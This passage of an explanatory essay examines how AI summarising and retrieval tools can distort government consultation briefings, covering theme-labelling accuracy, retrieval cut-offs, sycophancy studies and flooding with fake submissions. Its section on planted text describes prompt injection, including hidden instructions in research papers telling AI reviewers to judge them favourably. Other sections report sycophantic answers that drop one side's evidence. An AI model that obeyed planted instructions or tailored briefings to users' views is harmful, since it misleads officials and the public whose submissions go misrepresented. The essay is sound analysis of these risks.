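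i.AI also published Consult's scores in both phases for a separate set of responses from a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Since Consult's score nearly doubled between phases, the change of phase might also explain its lead on the main consultation.

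Anchoring is a further problem, because the Scottish and benefits reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, and leaving a box ticked takes less effort than deciding from scratch. In the Department for Transport's evaluation, its tool scored 0.75 against labels people had chosen without seeing its output, and 0.93 when people edited its output. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not account for the whole gap, but 0.75 is the safer guide to how often the tool and a person would agree independently.

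An early test of Consult used a stricter standard, in which a senior policy adviser decided the correct themes. Consult matched the adviser 62% of the time, and two other officials did so 70% to 73% of the time, according to DSIT. Together, the evaluations suggest that Consult assigns themes about as well as an ordinary human coder, but they do not establish that it does so better.

### The case for letting software sort

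These tools can be worth using even if they sort responses no better than people do. In the early test, the two officials agreed with each other on only 62% of the themes, so much of what counts as machine error is disagreement that two people would also have had. When a team divides up the work, Reid's letter may end up under "access to healthcare" or "winter sailings" depending on who reads it. Software at least applies the same instructions to every response. One of the Scottish officials told i.AI that Consult "takes away the bias", because individual analysts no longer project their own ideas onto the responses.

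A machine can also process every response. Human teams usually draw up their themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. Suppose 20 people out of 50,000 raise a particular point. The chance that a random sample of 200 includes any of them is

1 − (1 − 20/50,000)^200 ≈ 0.08

so a human team would start without that theme 92% of the time. Its members might add the theme when they came across it later, if they read that far. The Department for Transport notes that officials sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation.

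People get tired and make clerical mistakes too. In the early Consult test, officials skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases. i.AI has also checked for unequal treatment. In the benefits consultation, Consult's average score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. The Department for Transport found no consistent gap by age, education, ethnicity or first language, but its respondents came from an online research panel and probably wrote better English than some members of the public.

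Software can let respondents check how officials will see their comments. Greater Cambridge's planning service used a tool called PlanAI to summarise three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a related tool that summarises a comment as somebody submits it and lets them amend the summary. Reid could see "supports the timetable" and correct it immediately. Few councils could afford to have an official phone every respondent to check the summaries.

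Because a model sorts consistently, if it misapplies a theme, it repeats the mistake throughout the responses. On one Scottish question, more than half of the labels that reviewers removed belonged to a single theme. When ten people sort the responses, one may use a theme too freely and another too sparingly, so some of their errors cancel out.

### What an average score can hide

An average F1 score can be high even if a tool misses a theme completely. Suppose a consultation has three themes. Theme A has 900 mentions, and the tool labels it with precision and recall of 0.9. Theme B has 80 mentions, and both scores are 0.8. Theme C has 20 mentions, and the tool misses them all.

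| Theme | Mentions | Correctly found | Missed | Wrongly added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 0.80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 874 | 126 | 106 | |

A *pooled* score, also called a micro-average, treats all the labels as one large pile:

precision = 874 / (874 + 106) ≈ 0.89

recall = 874 / (874 + 126) ≈ 0.87

pooled F1 ≈ 0.88

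An *average across themes*, or macro-average, gives each theme equal weight:

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.57

Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliable a typical label is, and the second measures how well the tool handles a typical theme. A department that saw only the 0.88 would have no reason to suspect that a whole theme was missing from the results.

i.AI's method, which averages across responses, hides rare themes almost as well as pooling does. If 20 responses out of 1,000 mention only theme C, and all of them score 0, the average falls by just 0.02.

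In practice, the gap between the two scores can be much smaller than in this example. Makinson and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both scores for one Scottish question with ten themes. The pooled F1 is about 0.82 and the average across themes is about 0.78. Consult found 234 of the 250 mentions of theme A but only 5 of the 10 mentions of theme J, the rarest. Rarity doesn't fully explain the misses, because Consult found 11 of the 12 mentions of theme H but only 42 of the 71 mentions of theme F. A department would need the score for each theme to know where to check.

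i.AI pays more attention to rankings than to exact counts, on the grounds that the order of themes drives policy recommendations. It describes the effect of reviewers' corrections on the Scottish rankings as negligible. On that same question, no theme moved by more than one place. But one of the moves was at the top. Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to B's 277. After the corrections B came first, with 329 to A's 250. A briefing that named the public's main concern would have named the wrong one. On two of the other five questions, a theme moved five places.

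In its benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI (i.AI) excluded from the ranking check any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because a few extra mentions can move a small theme several places. This is statistically reasonable, but for a question with 5,000 checked answers it would exclude a theme that 240 people raised. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", meaning that the response made a substantive point that no theme covered. i.AI takes the low figure as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, though it amounts to about 3,200 answers.

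The Department for Transport tried to use its software to flag doubtful labels. Its team looked at the probability the model gave each label, expecting lower figures for wrong labels. The probabilities were all close to certainty, even for labels that human reviewers rejected. The department's tool now shows a confidence interval around each theme's share of responses. That interval reflects how the share might vary with a different set of respondents, and would be just as narrow if the model had misunderstood the theme.

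### What a count can and cannot tell a minister

Ranking views by frequency is useful when the question is how widely people hold them. If a department wants to know whether islanders would prefer a later boat, the 900th answer matters as much as the first. But the count describes only those who chose to respond, so the Department for Transport advises officials to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage. Organised responses also affect the totals. Of the 50,114 responses to the water call for evidence, 48,345 came through four campaigns. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports a vaping consultation in which bots outnumbered people until officials removed them.

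Ranking points by how many responses mention them fails when a single response reveals a decisive fact. Suppose a harbour engineer writes to the ferry consultation that the island's pier cannot take the new boat at low tide. If she is right, the timetable cannot work, whatever the other respondents think of it. A second engineer confirming the problem would add some confidence, but a hundred more would add very little. Yet in a list ranked by frequency, the pier comes last with one mention, as if her report were an unpopular opinion. The minister needs somebody to ring the harbour and check whether it is true.

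The water commission dealt with part of this problem by using people as well as software. It published lists of the top five themes for its open questions. When asked what they most wanted from the water system, 361 people wrote in their own answer. Nationalisation came first, at 19%, and regulation and accountability came fifth, at 9%, or about 32 people. The list does not show what came sixth. However, the Independent Water Commission (2025) also had policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators, environmental groups and others. A technical fact from a water company therefore had a good chance of reaching someone who would recognise it, while the same fact in a member of the public's answer to question 10 was more likely to be counted in a percentage.

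The Department for Transport has a more general remedy. Alongside the main themes, its tool identifies "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to the policy. Officials review both lists. In the department's pilots, the final lists contained 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. If the ferry consultation had used this method, Reid's suggestion about vehicles on the 8.10 boat could have reached the minister even if few other people had made it.

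It is hard to know how many rare points the search misses. The department reports that its tool found 90% of the golden insights in the final lists, but officials had built those lists from the tool's own suggestions and a random sample of responses. The random sample would seldom have included a rare point that the tool had overlooked, just as a human team's sample of 200 usually misses one. A model also makes the first judgement about what matters to the policy.

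### Where an item stands in the list

Readers pay most attention to the top of a list. The best-known evidence comes from a study of web searches, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), in which the American psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants chose between the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, about whom most knew nothing. They read short biographies, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order of the search results favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

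Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as the proportional rise in support for the favoured candidate:

(support after − support before) / support before

In a large online experiment with Americans, the number of people who supported a candidate rose by 37.1% after they saw search results biased in that candidate's favor. For comparison, a rise from 50 supporters to 68 in a group of 100 would be 36%. Few participants noticed the bias, especially when the researchers placed one result for the other side near the top.

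These conditions favoured an effect, because participants knew little about the candidates, had one source and spent only a few minutes on it. The effect was smaller among Indian voters, who took part during a real election campaign. A minister who has followed ferry policy for years is probably harder to sway than a Californian asked to choose between candidates for Australian prime minister, but ministers also decide many things on which they have no settled view.

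Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017). They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries for three new experiments. The shift was 39.0% with no warning, 22.1% when an alert told participants that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% with a more detailed alert. Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect.

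A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that order alone changes minds. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues showed people search results on one of five debated topics. The results were balanced overall, but some rankings put one side's pages first. Participants' attitudes changed by about the same amount whichever ranking they saw. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had opened.

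The two sets of findings are consistent if rank matters mainly because people stop reading. Few searchers reach the last page of 30 results, so a biased order gives them a biased sample, but order may have little effect on a short list that they read to the end. If so, a minister who reads a list of ten themes is affected more by whether dialysis is on the list than by whether it comes fourth or eighth. However, none of these experiments used officials or briefings, and many search pages now open with an AI summary.

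### What a retrieval tool never passes on

A minister or official who asks a chatbot about a consultation gets a much harsher cut-off than a top ten. The 50,000 responses are usually too long for a model to process at once, so many tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search step selects some passages and the model writes its answer from those. A typical tool works like this:

1. It divides the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
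2. It turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.
3. It turns the user's question into a vector in the same way.
4. It scores each passage by how closely its vector d points in the same direction as the question's vector q:

   similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

5. It passes the k passages with the highest scores to the model, where k is a number that the developer has chosen, such as 20.

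If a system retrieves only the 20 highest-scoring passages (k = 20), the passage in 21st place has no influence on the answer, even if its score is almost the same as that of the passage above it. If 300 passages are relevant to the question, recall cannot exceed 20/300, or about 7%, however good the search is.

The score also measures resemblance to the question, which is a poor guide to importance. If the minister asks, "What problems do people have with the winter timetable?", hundreds of people have written something close to "I have a problem with the winter timetable", and their responses can fill all 20 places. Reid's letter opens by supporting the summer timetable and then discusses the 6.40 boat and dialysis, so it may well score lower. The minister would probably find it by asking about hospital patients, but has no reason to ask without having heard about them.

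Twenty passages also cannot show how many respondents hold a view. If the chatbot answers that "most respondents" are worried about cost, this describes at best most of the passages it received. Consult, despite its faults, assigns themes to every response before anyone sees a total, so it is much better suited to counting.

Developers can reduce these problems. A larger k lets in more passages, although the model may then neglect those in the middle. Another method, *maximal marginal relevance*, dates from 1998. It chooses passages one at a time and gives each remaining passage the score

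λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the tool ignores repetition. At a lower setting, the second near-identical complaint about winter loses points for resembling the first, which leaves more room for Reid. Newer assistants can also search several times with different wording, but each search has its own cut-off. A simple addition would be to show the user how many passages matched and how many the model received.

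It is hard to tell whether such fixes work in a particular department. Jeni Tennison chairs a panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service on responsible AI. She writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that the panel has seen how hard it is to evaluate models' answers even when they draw on retrieved documents, especially where public bodies have no collection of questions with good, correct answers. An official without such a collection can still check the chatbot's answer against the 20 passages it used, but somebody has to search the other responses to find out whether those were the right 20.

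## How prompts, suppliers and submitters can steer a briefing

A model can leave Anna Reid's patients out of a summary without anyone intending it. People can also skew a briefing, deliberately or by accident. Officials can do it through the prompts they write, suppliers through how they train and instruct a model, and campaigners, companies and foreign governments through the material the model reads.

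### One question about 1,162 grants

In early 2025 Justin Fox, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. His prompt, which is among the court exhibits listed in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) He instructed ChatGPT to start its answer with "Yes" or "No" and use fewer than 120 characters. That April the endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

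The words "at all" in the prompt set a very low bar, and a limit of 120 characters leaves little room to express doubt. The Miami Herald reports that a former DOGE employee testified he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Reid's letter relates in some way to both support for the timetable and opposition to it, so the answer would be yes whichever one an official asked about. The official's choice of question would therefore decide which pile the letter went into.

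Several scholarly organisations sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that she held the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, she also called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", which leaves officials responsible for what it flagged. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* notes that the endowment has since begun restoring grants.

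This proves that a prompt contributed to a government decision. It is much less clear how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. At least about 240 of the cancelled grants were not among the 1,162, and the spreadsheet that held ChatGPT's answers also held recommendations from the endowment's staff. Fox also had his own list of keywords, such as "tribal" and "melting pot", for finding what he called the "Craziest Grants". He was so sure of what he was looking for that he would probably have found many such grants with a keyword search.

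### Two politicians, two verdicts

Officials can also tilt an answer with details they add only to be helpful. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026), AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, tested the kind of prompt an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asks a model to answer two emails. Each reply must say whether the evidence better supports strong regulation of AI (A) or caution about it (B).

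In the first email, the office of Saskia Esken, a politician in the centre-left SPD, supports strong regulation and worries that large companies will otherwise entrench their power. In the second, the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU worries that sweeping rules will burden smaller firms. Both ask for an evidence-based answer that acknowledges uncertainty. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured A and Merz's office that it favoured B, both times with medium confidence.

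AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of changing the politician. But the emails also stated opposite worries and had different subject lines, so the test cannot show the effect of the name alone. The prompt also included an instruction to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which could reasonably be read as a request for arguments supporting the recipient's view. AlgorithmWatch stresses that its tests were small and that the pattern did not always appear. Some similar changes had no such effect, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that the question invited it to support a particular view.

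The test still matters because it resembles what officials learn to do. Some of the guidance and training that AlgorithmWatch reviewed advises them to add context such as "this is for Minister X". A minister who then reads that the evidence supports their position cannot know that another minister's office would have been told the opposite.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views that a user states or seems to hold. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two triggers. They gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of an American policy question. One item said that stricter air quality rules had brought a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in factories' compliance costs. Sometimes the prompt added a description of the user's political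 type, sometimes a first-person opinion, sometimes both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 under test, then judged each answer for its political lean and for specific faults:

| What the prompt revealed about the user | Answers treating one position as the only defensible one | Answers leaving out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
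| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The last column is the most worrying for a briefing because a stated opinion tripled the share of answers that left out one side's material, even though the news item was the same.

A political label alone shifted the lean of all 13 models. The resulting answers had fewer obvious faults than those that followed a stated opinion, so a reader would find the tilt harder to spot. The models that responded most to labels also tended to respond least to opinions. Llama 3.3 70B shifted a good deal with opinions and comparatively little with labels. Kimi K2.5 shifted widely with labels but moved against stated opinions, leaning left when the user's view leaned right and vice versa, so a department that tested for sycophancy only with opinionated prompts would have found none in it.

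The percentages are rough. The prompts asked for a short opinion, which is more likely to be slanted than a summary. The judging models' scores also agreed only moderately with people's in a check of 100 answers.

The wording of a question can steer a model's answer, just as a stated opinion can. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of matched questions, changing only terms associated with one side of a debate, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models averaged 4.2%, but they differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

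These terms aren't exact synonyms, so a shift is not always a mistake. It is still awkward for a civil service, because departments tend to adopt their minister's vocabulary. An official who types the government's usual phrase for a policy may be steering the model toward one answer without holding any view. Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect than changing the terminology, 1.14 points compared with 0.74 on a five-point scale. For example, a question about immigration might open with pressure on public services or with economic growth.

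Two papers give reason not to overstate this. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) put a moral judgement in the prompt and varied who it was attributed to. Models followed it most readily when it was presented as their own earlier view, but this effect and the effect of framing were both much smaller in the five newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined how people used a model's advice. The model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it made less polarised decisions on average, and more accurate ones where a correct answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the reduction in polarisation.

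So a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. But in that experiment, the people who received the advice had asked the questions themselves. In a ministry, an official writes the prompt and the minister reads the result, so the minister gets advice fitted to the official's assumptions without ever seeing the prompt.

### The name on the argument

AlgorithmWatch's other main test changed only the named source of an argument. A model rated a short case for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the text was attributed to KOF, an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was very unlikely to have said this.

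These figures are less reliable than they look. Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch report, ran 26 such evaluations in which one model questioned another. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that the nuclear ratings came from a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 4. The model rated the same text seven times in a row, first with no source named, which it rated 0.72, and last with the text attributed to KOF. By then its earlier ratings were part of the conversation, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the order. In eight of the 26 evaluations, all seven ratings were identical. In October 2026, Loi withdrew the effect sizes he had calculated from these runs.

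His follow-up is much stronger. It collected 2,976 ratings from six systems, each in a separate request, and registered the plan in advance. The idea was to cross two sources with two opposing texts. With GPT-6 Sol, an argument about AI and national security averaged 0.359 under the name of the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 under College Republicans. An argument about AI and civil rights averaged 0.742 and 0.721. The gap between the sources is therefore

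security text: 0.639 − 0.359 = 0.280

civil rights text: 0.721 − 0.742 = −0.021

and the two gaps differ by about 0.30. If GPT-6 Sol simply trusted College Republicans more, the gap would be the same for both texts. If one text were simply better, both sources would score higher on it by the same amount. The rating must depend on how the source and the content go together. Not every system did this to a noticeable degree, and GPT-4o showed little sign of it on the pairs tested.

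Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had found a similar effect across four models and 192,000 assessments. In one example that Loi quotes, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacies even more than they bias models'.

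Loi rightly argues that officials should not strip out the names. If the harbour engineer writes that the pier cannot take the new boat, her job is a good reason to take the claim seriously, and a summary that hid it would lose something important. An argument can even gain weight from an unexpected source, since an anti-nuclear group that endorses nuclear power must have had a strong reason. Claude Sonnet 4 used this logic in one conversation and the opposite logic in another. Loi wants models to judge separately whether the source really said this, whether it is credible on the subject, and whether the argument is any good. If a briefing kept these three judgments separate, a minister could disagree with just one of them.

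### What a supplier can change

Unlike an official's prompt, which affects one briefing, a supplier's choices affect every user. The supplier makes these choices in *training*, which determines the answers a model tends to give, and in the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the system prompt without permission to produce a particular response on a political topic, and it began publishing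 the prompts. Neither episode is known to have affected a government briefing, but an instruction to ignore certain sources, like the one found in February, would matter in one.

Fu and colleagues tested how far such instructions reach by using the system prompt to assign five models a political character. In three of the models, the assigned character explained between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in how far left or right the answers leaned. It barely changed how far a user's own politics could pull the model from its new starting point. A supplier's slant and an official's slant can therefore add up, and using the system prompt to give the model a moderate character does not cure sycophancy.

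It is easier to show that training affects a model's output than to explain why. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, 2026) found that models have built-in preferences for some sources. These preferences can outweigh the content and persist even when the prompt tells the model to avoid them. They help explain a left-leaning skew in news recommendations, though nobody has established that a developer intended the skew. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines whether models' refusals reflect political control. It pairs requests that differ mainly in the government concerned, such as help with a petition against campaign-finance rules in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Xiamen or in Ottawa and Calgary. It argues that authoritarian control of information carries over into models' safety rules.

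Refusals vary by supplier even on ordinary political questions. When prompts included a short biography of the user, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 59% of the time, and it failed to answer more often when the biography was conservative. Omissions are a bigger problem for a briefing than refusals, because an official can see a refusal but may not notice when a model answers and leaves out topics it tends to avoid.

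The wider worry is that governments will depend on AI suppliers. Dunn reports that in almost every interview he asked whether it was paranoid to think that Britain was handing power to models built in the United States and China. He says even the most optimistic advocates of AI thought the argument reasonable. This is evidence that insiders are concerned, but it does not show that any supplier has tilted advice to a minister. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the more practical point to Stokel-Walker that once a government relies on a model, outages, sudden changes to the model or pressure from the vendor could alter its decisions.

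Germany's federal guidelines set a goal of reducing reliance on American companies, while Britain's Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 officials ChatGPT, according to AlgorithmWatch. Switzerland's internal chatbot, GovGPT, runs on Meta's open-weight Llama. A government that runs Llama itself still inherits whatever Meta's training put into the model, but Meta cannot suddenly change the government's copy.

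A supplier could also shape policy without any political aim, if officials everywhere receive the same easy answer. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may have happened with the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the published rates. They found that several chatbots, when asked how to solve trade deficits, offered the same formula along with warnings about its risks. AlgorithmWatch calls the link unprovable, and the formula was simple enough for an official to think of without a chatbot.

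### Flooding the record

People can influence a briefing without access to the model or the prompt if they can write enough of the source material. Britain's 2023 vaping consultation received 118,756 responses, of which officials classed 90,835 as fraudulent. IBTimes UK reports that all but two of the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If everyone answered that question, including the fraudulent responses would have cut support to about 19%, and a minister would have read that the public overwhelmingly opposed the policy.

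The defence worked because the attack was crude. The fake responses arrived at high speed from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. Researchers who studied the case could not establish who organised it or exactly why, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026).

A California case came closer to changing a decision. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would impose fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the agency's security team wrote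 to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, since an agenda item normally attracts a handful of comments. The emails may well have tipped the close vote, but nobody has proved it, and there was other pressure against the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, the campaign's organiser said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many people spoke against the cost at the meeting. Five replies are also too few to show how many comments were fake. Even if they were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive describes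 the campaign as outreach to more than half a million real people.

The *Los Angeles Times* opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar complaints in the San Francisco Bay Area, where emails about clean air rules carried the names of ten residents who denied sending them.

Duplicate wording will be a poorer clue in future, because a language model can phrase the same objection in thousands of ways. The researcher Chris Schmitz suggested to Stokel-Walker that governments limit each citizen to one submission. This would require some proof of identity, which may put off genuine respondents. An easier defence is for officials to stop treating the number of submissions as a vote and look for new facts and arguments instead. The 20,000th copy of an objection then adds nothing, even if it is worded differently.

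Flooding can also happen without a campaign. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the head of a body for council lawyers as saying that complaints used to average two pages and most are now ten times as long. Some councils are considering using AI to summarise the AI-generated complaints. Ombudsmen are setting length limits instead, but these can also remove what a submitter wanted to say, as when the ferry consultation's 140-character box cut off Reid's remedy.

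### Planted and hidden text

A briefing tool that searches the web can pick up material planted for it to find. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a Chinese television investigation into Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours after fake reviews and rankings appeared. The article also discusses leaked documents from a sanctioned Moscow firm about a plan for reference sites and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

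Estimates of how well this works on political subjects differ. In a 2025 study, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. A later academic study put the figure near 5%, with failures concentrated in *data voids*, subjects with little reliable material. This suggests that the risk is lower for a briefing on inflation than for one on a minor party in a small country, where an official is also least likely to notice a mistake. However, neither study tested government briefings. Restricting a tool to an approved set of documents removes most of the risk, but it also excludes useful sources that nobody thought to approve.

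Submitters can also put instructions to the model in their documents, sometimes in a form that a human reader would not see. This is called *prompt injection*. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, that contained instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. A company could try the same in a consultation response. Software can remove invisible text, and developers train models not to follow instructions in documents, but neither defence is complete. If the model labels each response separately, a planted instruction affects only the response that contains it.

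### Who could notice

The three kinds of steering leave very different traces:

| Source of the tilt | Who could notice it | What evidence remains | Known effect on a government decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's prompt | A colleague who sees the prompt or asks the question another way | The prompt and answer, if somebody kept them | Proved in the humanities grants case |
| Supplier's choices | Somebody who compares several models, or one model over time | Different answers to the same question, but seldom the reason | None shown |
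| Submitted or planted material | Staff who handle the raw responses or open the web sources | The texts, technical data such as internet addresses, and the supposed senders | Likely but unproved in California, prevented in the UK |

Bias from an official's own prompts is the easiest kind to test for. AlgorithmWatch supports advice to try several prompts for the same task, and anyone can repeat a question using the other party's name or vocabulary. The same swap can serve as a formal audit, but outsiders can rarely do one because they don't usually have access to the prompts. Fox's prompts became public because scholars sued.

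Repeating a question does not protect against a supplier that steers its model. If every official in a department uses the same model, the answers they get will tend to agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Users noticed the May 2025 change to Grok because its answers were absurd. But a slight, steady preference for one side's sources would look much like the uneven translations that Lerner and Yvon measured in the European Parliament, which nobody has suggested a developer intended.

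## How a changed summary changes a decision

Leaving Anna Reid's warning about her patients out of the summary changes the ferry timetable only if including it would have led the official to a different decision. That depends on how close the decision was and on what the official concludes from a summary that contains no warning.

### One warning and a 10% threshold

Suppose the official in charge will stop the timetable if the chance of serious harm exceeds 10%, and puts that chance at 5% before reading anything. A worried letter doesn't prove harm, because people also write worried letters about harmless schemes. Say that a warning like Reid's turns up in 80% of consultations on harmful schemes and 20% of consultations on harmless ones. Out of 1,000 schemes like this one:

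| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

An official who reads the warning knows that the timetable is one of the 230 schemes that drew one. The chance of serious harm is therefore

40 / 230 ≈ 17.4%

and the official stops the timetable. If the summary drops the warning and the official reads nothing into its absence, the estimate stays at 5% and the timetable goes ahead. If the official trusts the summary to report any warning, they will place the timetable among the other 770 schemes:

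10 / 770 ≈ 1.3%

The official is now more confident in the timetable than before the consultation, although the consultation produced a warning.

The same arithmetic works for other starting points if we use odds. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A warning multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, and the absence of a warning multiplies them by 20/80 = 1/4:

warning: 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, which is a chance of 4/23 ≈ 17.4%

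no warning: 1/19 × 1/4 = 1/76, which is a chance of 1/77 ≈ 1.3%

Softer wording can have the same result as an omission. Suppose the summary says that the timetable "could affect some patients' travel to appointments", and the official thinks this remark is only twice as likely if the scheme is harmful as if it is not. The odds of harm become 2/19, a chance of about 9.5%. The timetable goes ahead, even though the summary mentioned the problem.

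Many omissions don't change the decision. An official whose initial estimate is 1% would raise it to only 3.9% after reading the warning, and would approve the timetable either way. With these numbers, dropping the warning reverses the decision of an official who starts between 2.7% and 10%, if the official doesn't treat its absence as evidence. For an official who trusts the summary to be complete, the range widens to between 2.7% and 30.8%. Someone who starts at 20%, for example, would have stopped the timetable without any consultation, but a trusted summary with no warning lowers the estimate to 5.9%, so the official approves it.

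The warnings in this example are worth passing on, even though 190 of the 230 concern harmless schemes. A 10% threshold implies that the official considers letting a harmful scheme through nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If stopping a harmless scheme counts as 1 unit of harm, an official who sees every warning stops 190 harmless schemes and lets 10 harmful ones through, for a total of 190 + 9 × 10 = 280 units. An official who sees no warnings, and whose estimate of the risk stays at 5%, lets all 50 harmful schemes through, for a total of 9 × 50 = 450 units.

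### What readers think

Few officials calculate like this, so experiments are needed to measure how much a summary influences its readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

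The summaries gave readers no new information. Each was an extreme case of inclusion bias, and anyone could have corrected for it by reading the rest of the page. Even so, on a six-point scale, people who saw a benefit summary were 0.38 points more favourable than the control group, and people who saw a harm summary were 0.40 points less favourable.

Researchers often report such shifts as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here each summary moved its readers away from the control group by a d of about 0.25, in opposite directions. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the benefit summary would be more favourable than a random member of the control group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. That is a small shift, but a minister always gets some summary,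 so it makes more sense to compare the two summaries. The gap between their readers was 0.77 points, or a d of about 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also varied where the summary appeared. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, as anchoring would predict, but the difference was clear only for harm summaries.

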